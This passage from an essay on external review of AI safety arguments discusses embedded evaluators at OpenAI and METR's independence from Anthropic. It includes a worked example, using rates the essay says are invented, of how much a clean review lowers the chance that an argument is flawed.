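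OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some problems arise while the company is still developing the model and using it internally. These problems may also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test from outside. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the correction about training in 2025 supports it, since METR could find that error only by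 questioning the company.

Others doubt that the arrangement gives reviewers enough independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR's published objections show that its staff are willing to criticise Anthropic, but do not show that METR has such authority. In banking, authority is one of the conditions for effective challenge.

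### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 30% of safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer objects to 60% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for arguments about AI risk. The table shows the results for 1,000 arguments.

| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 300 | 700 | 30% |
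| One reviewer, no objection | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| Two independent reviewers, no objection from either | 48 | 448 | 10% |
| Two reviewers with the same blind spots, no objection | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| A reviewer who objects to 40% of both kinds, no objection | 180 | 420 | 30% |

A clean review from the first reviewer lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 18%, which is useful but far from proof that the argument is sound. An objection would raise the chance to 56%, which would not prove a flaw either.

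The reviewer in the last row is just as busy but provides no information, because the objections don't depend on whether the argument is flawed. A reviewer's usefulness depends on the difference between the two rates, which can't be measured by counting objections or accepted changes.

With the rates in this example, each clean review from another independent reviewer halves the odds of a flaw, and it would take six of them to bring the chance below 1%. An organisation that wants to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely therefore cannot rely mainly on a reviewer finding nothing wrong.

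METR objected to parts of every argument but agreed with all four conclusions, including the one it reviewed in November. All four may have been right. METR said it would probably have rejected the May conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, which suggests that it does not agree automatically. But since none of the four conclusions is known to be false, these reviews cannot show how often METR would catch a false one.

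A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers can both be independent of the company and still make the same mistakes. For example, if both rely on the company's data, they will both miss an error in it unless one of them asks to see the original records.

Each of OpenAI's four assessors works within its own agreed scope, so they may not all review the same parts of the argument. If their scopes do not overlap, each part will have had only one outside reviewer.
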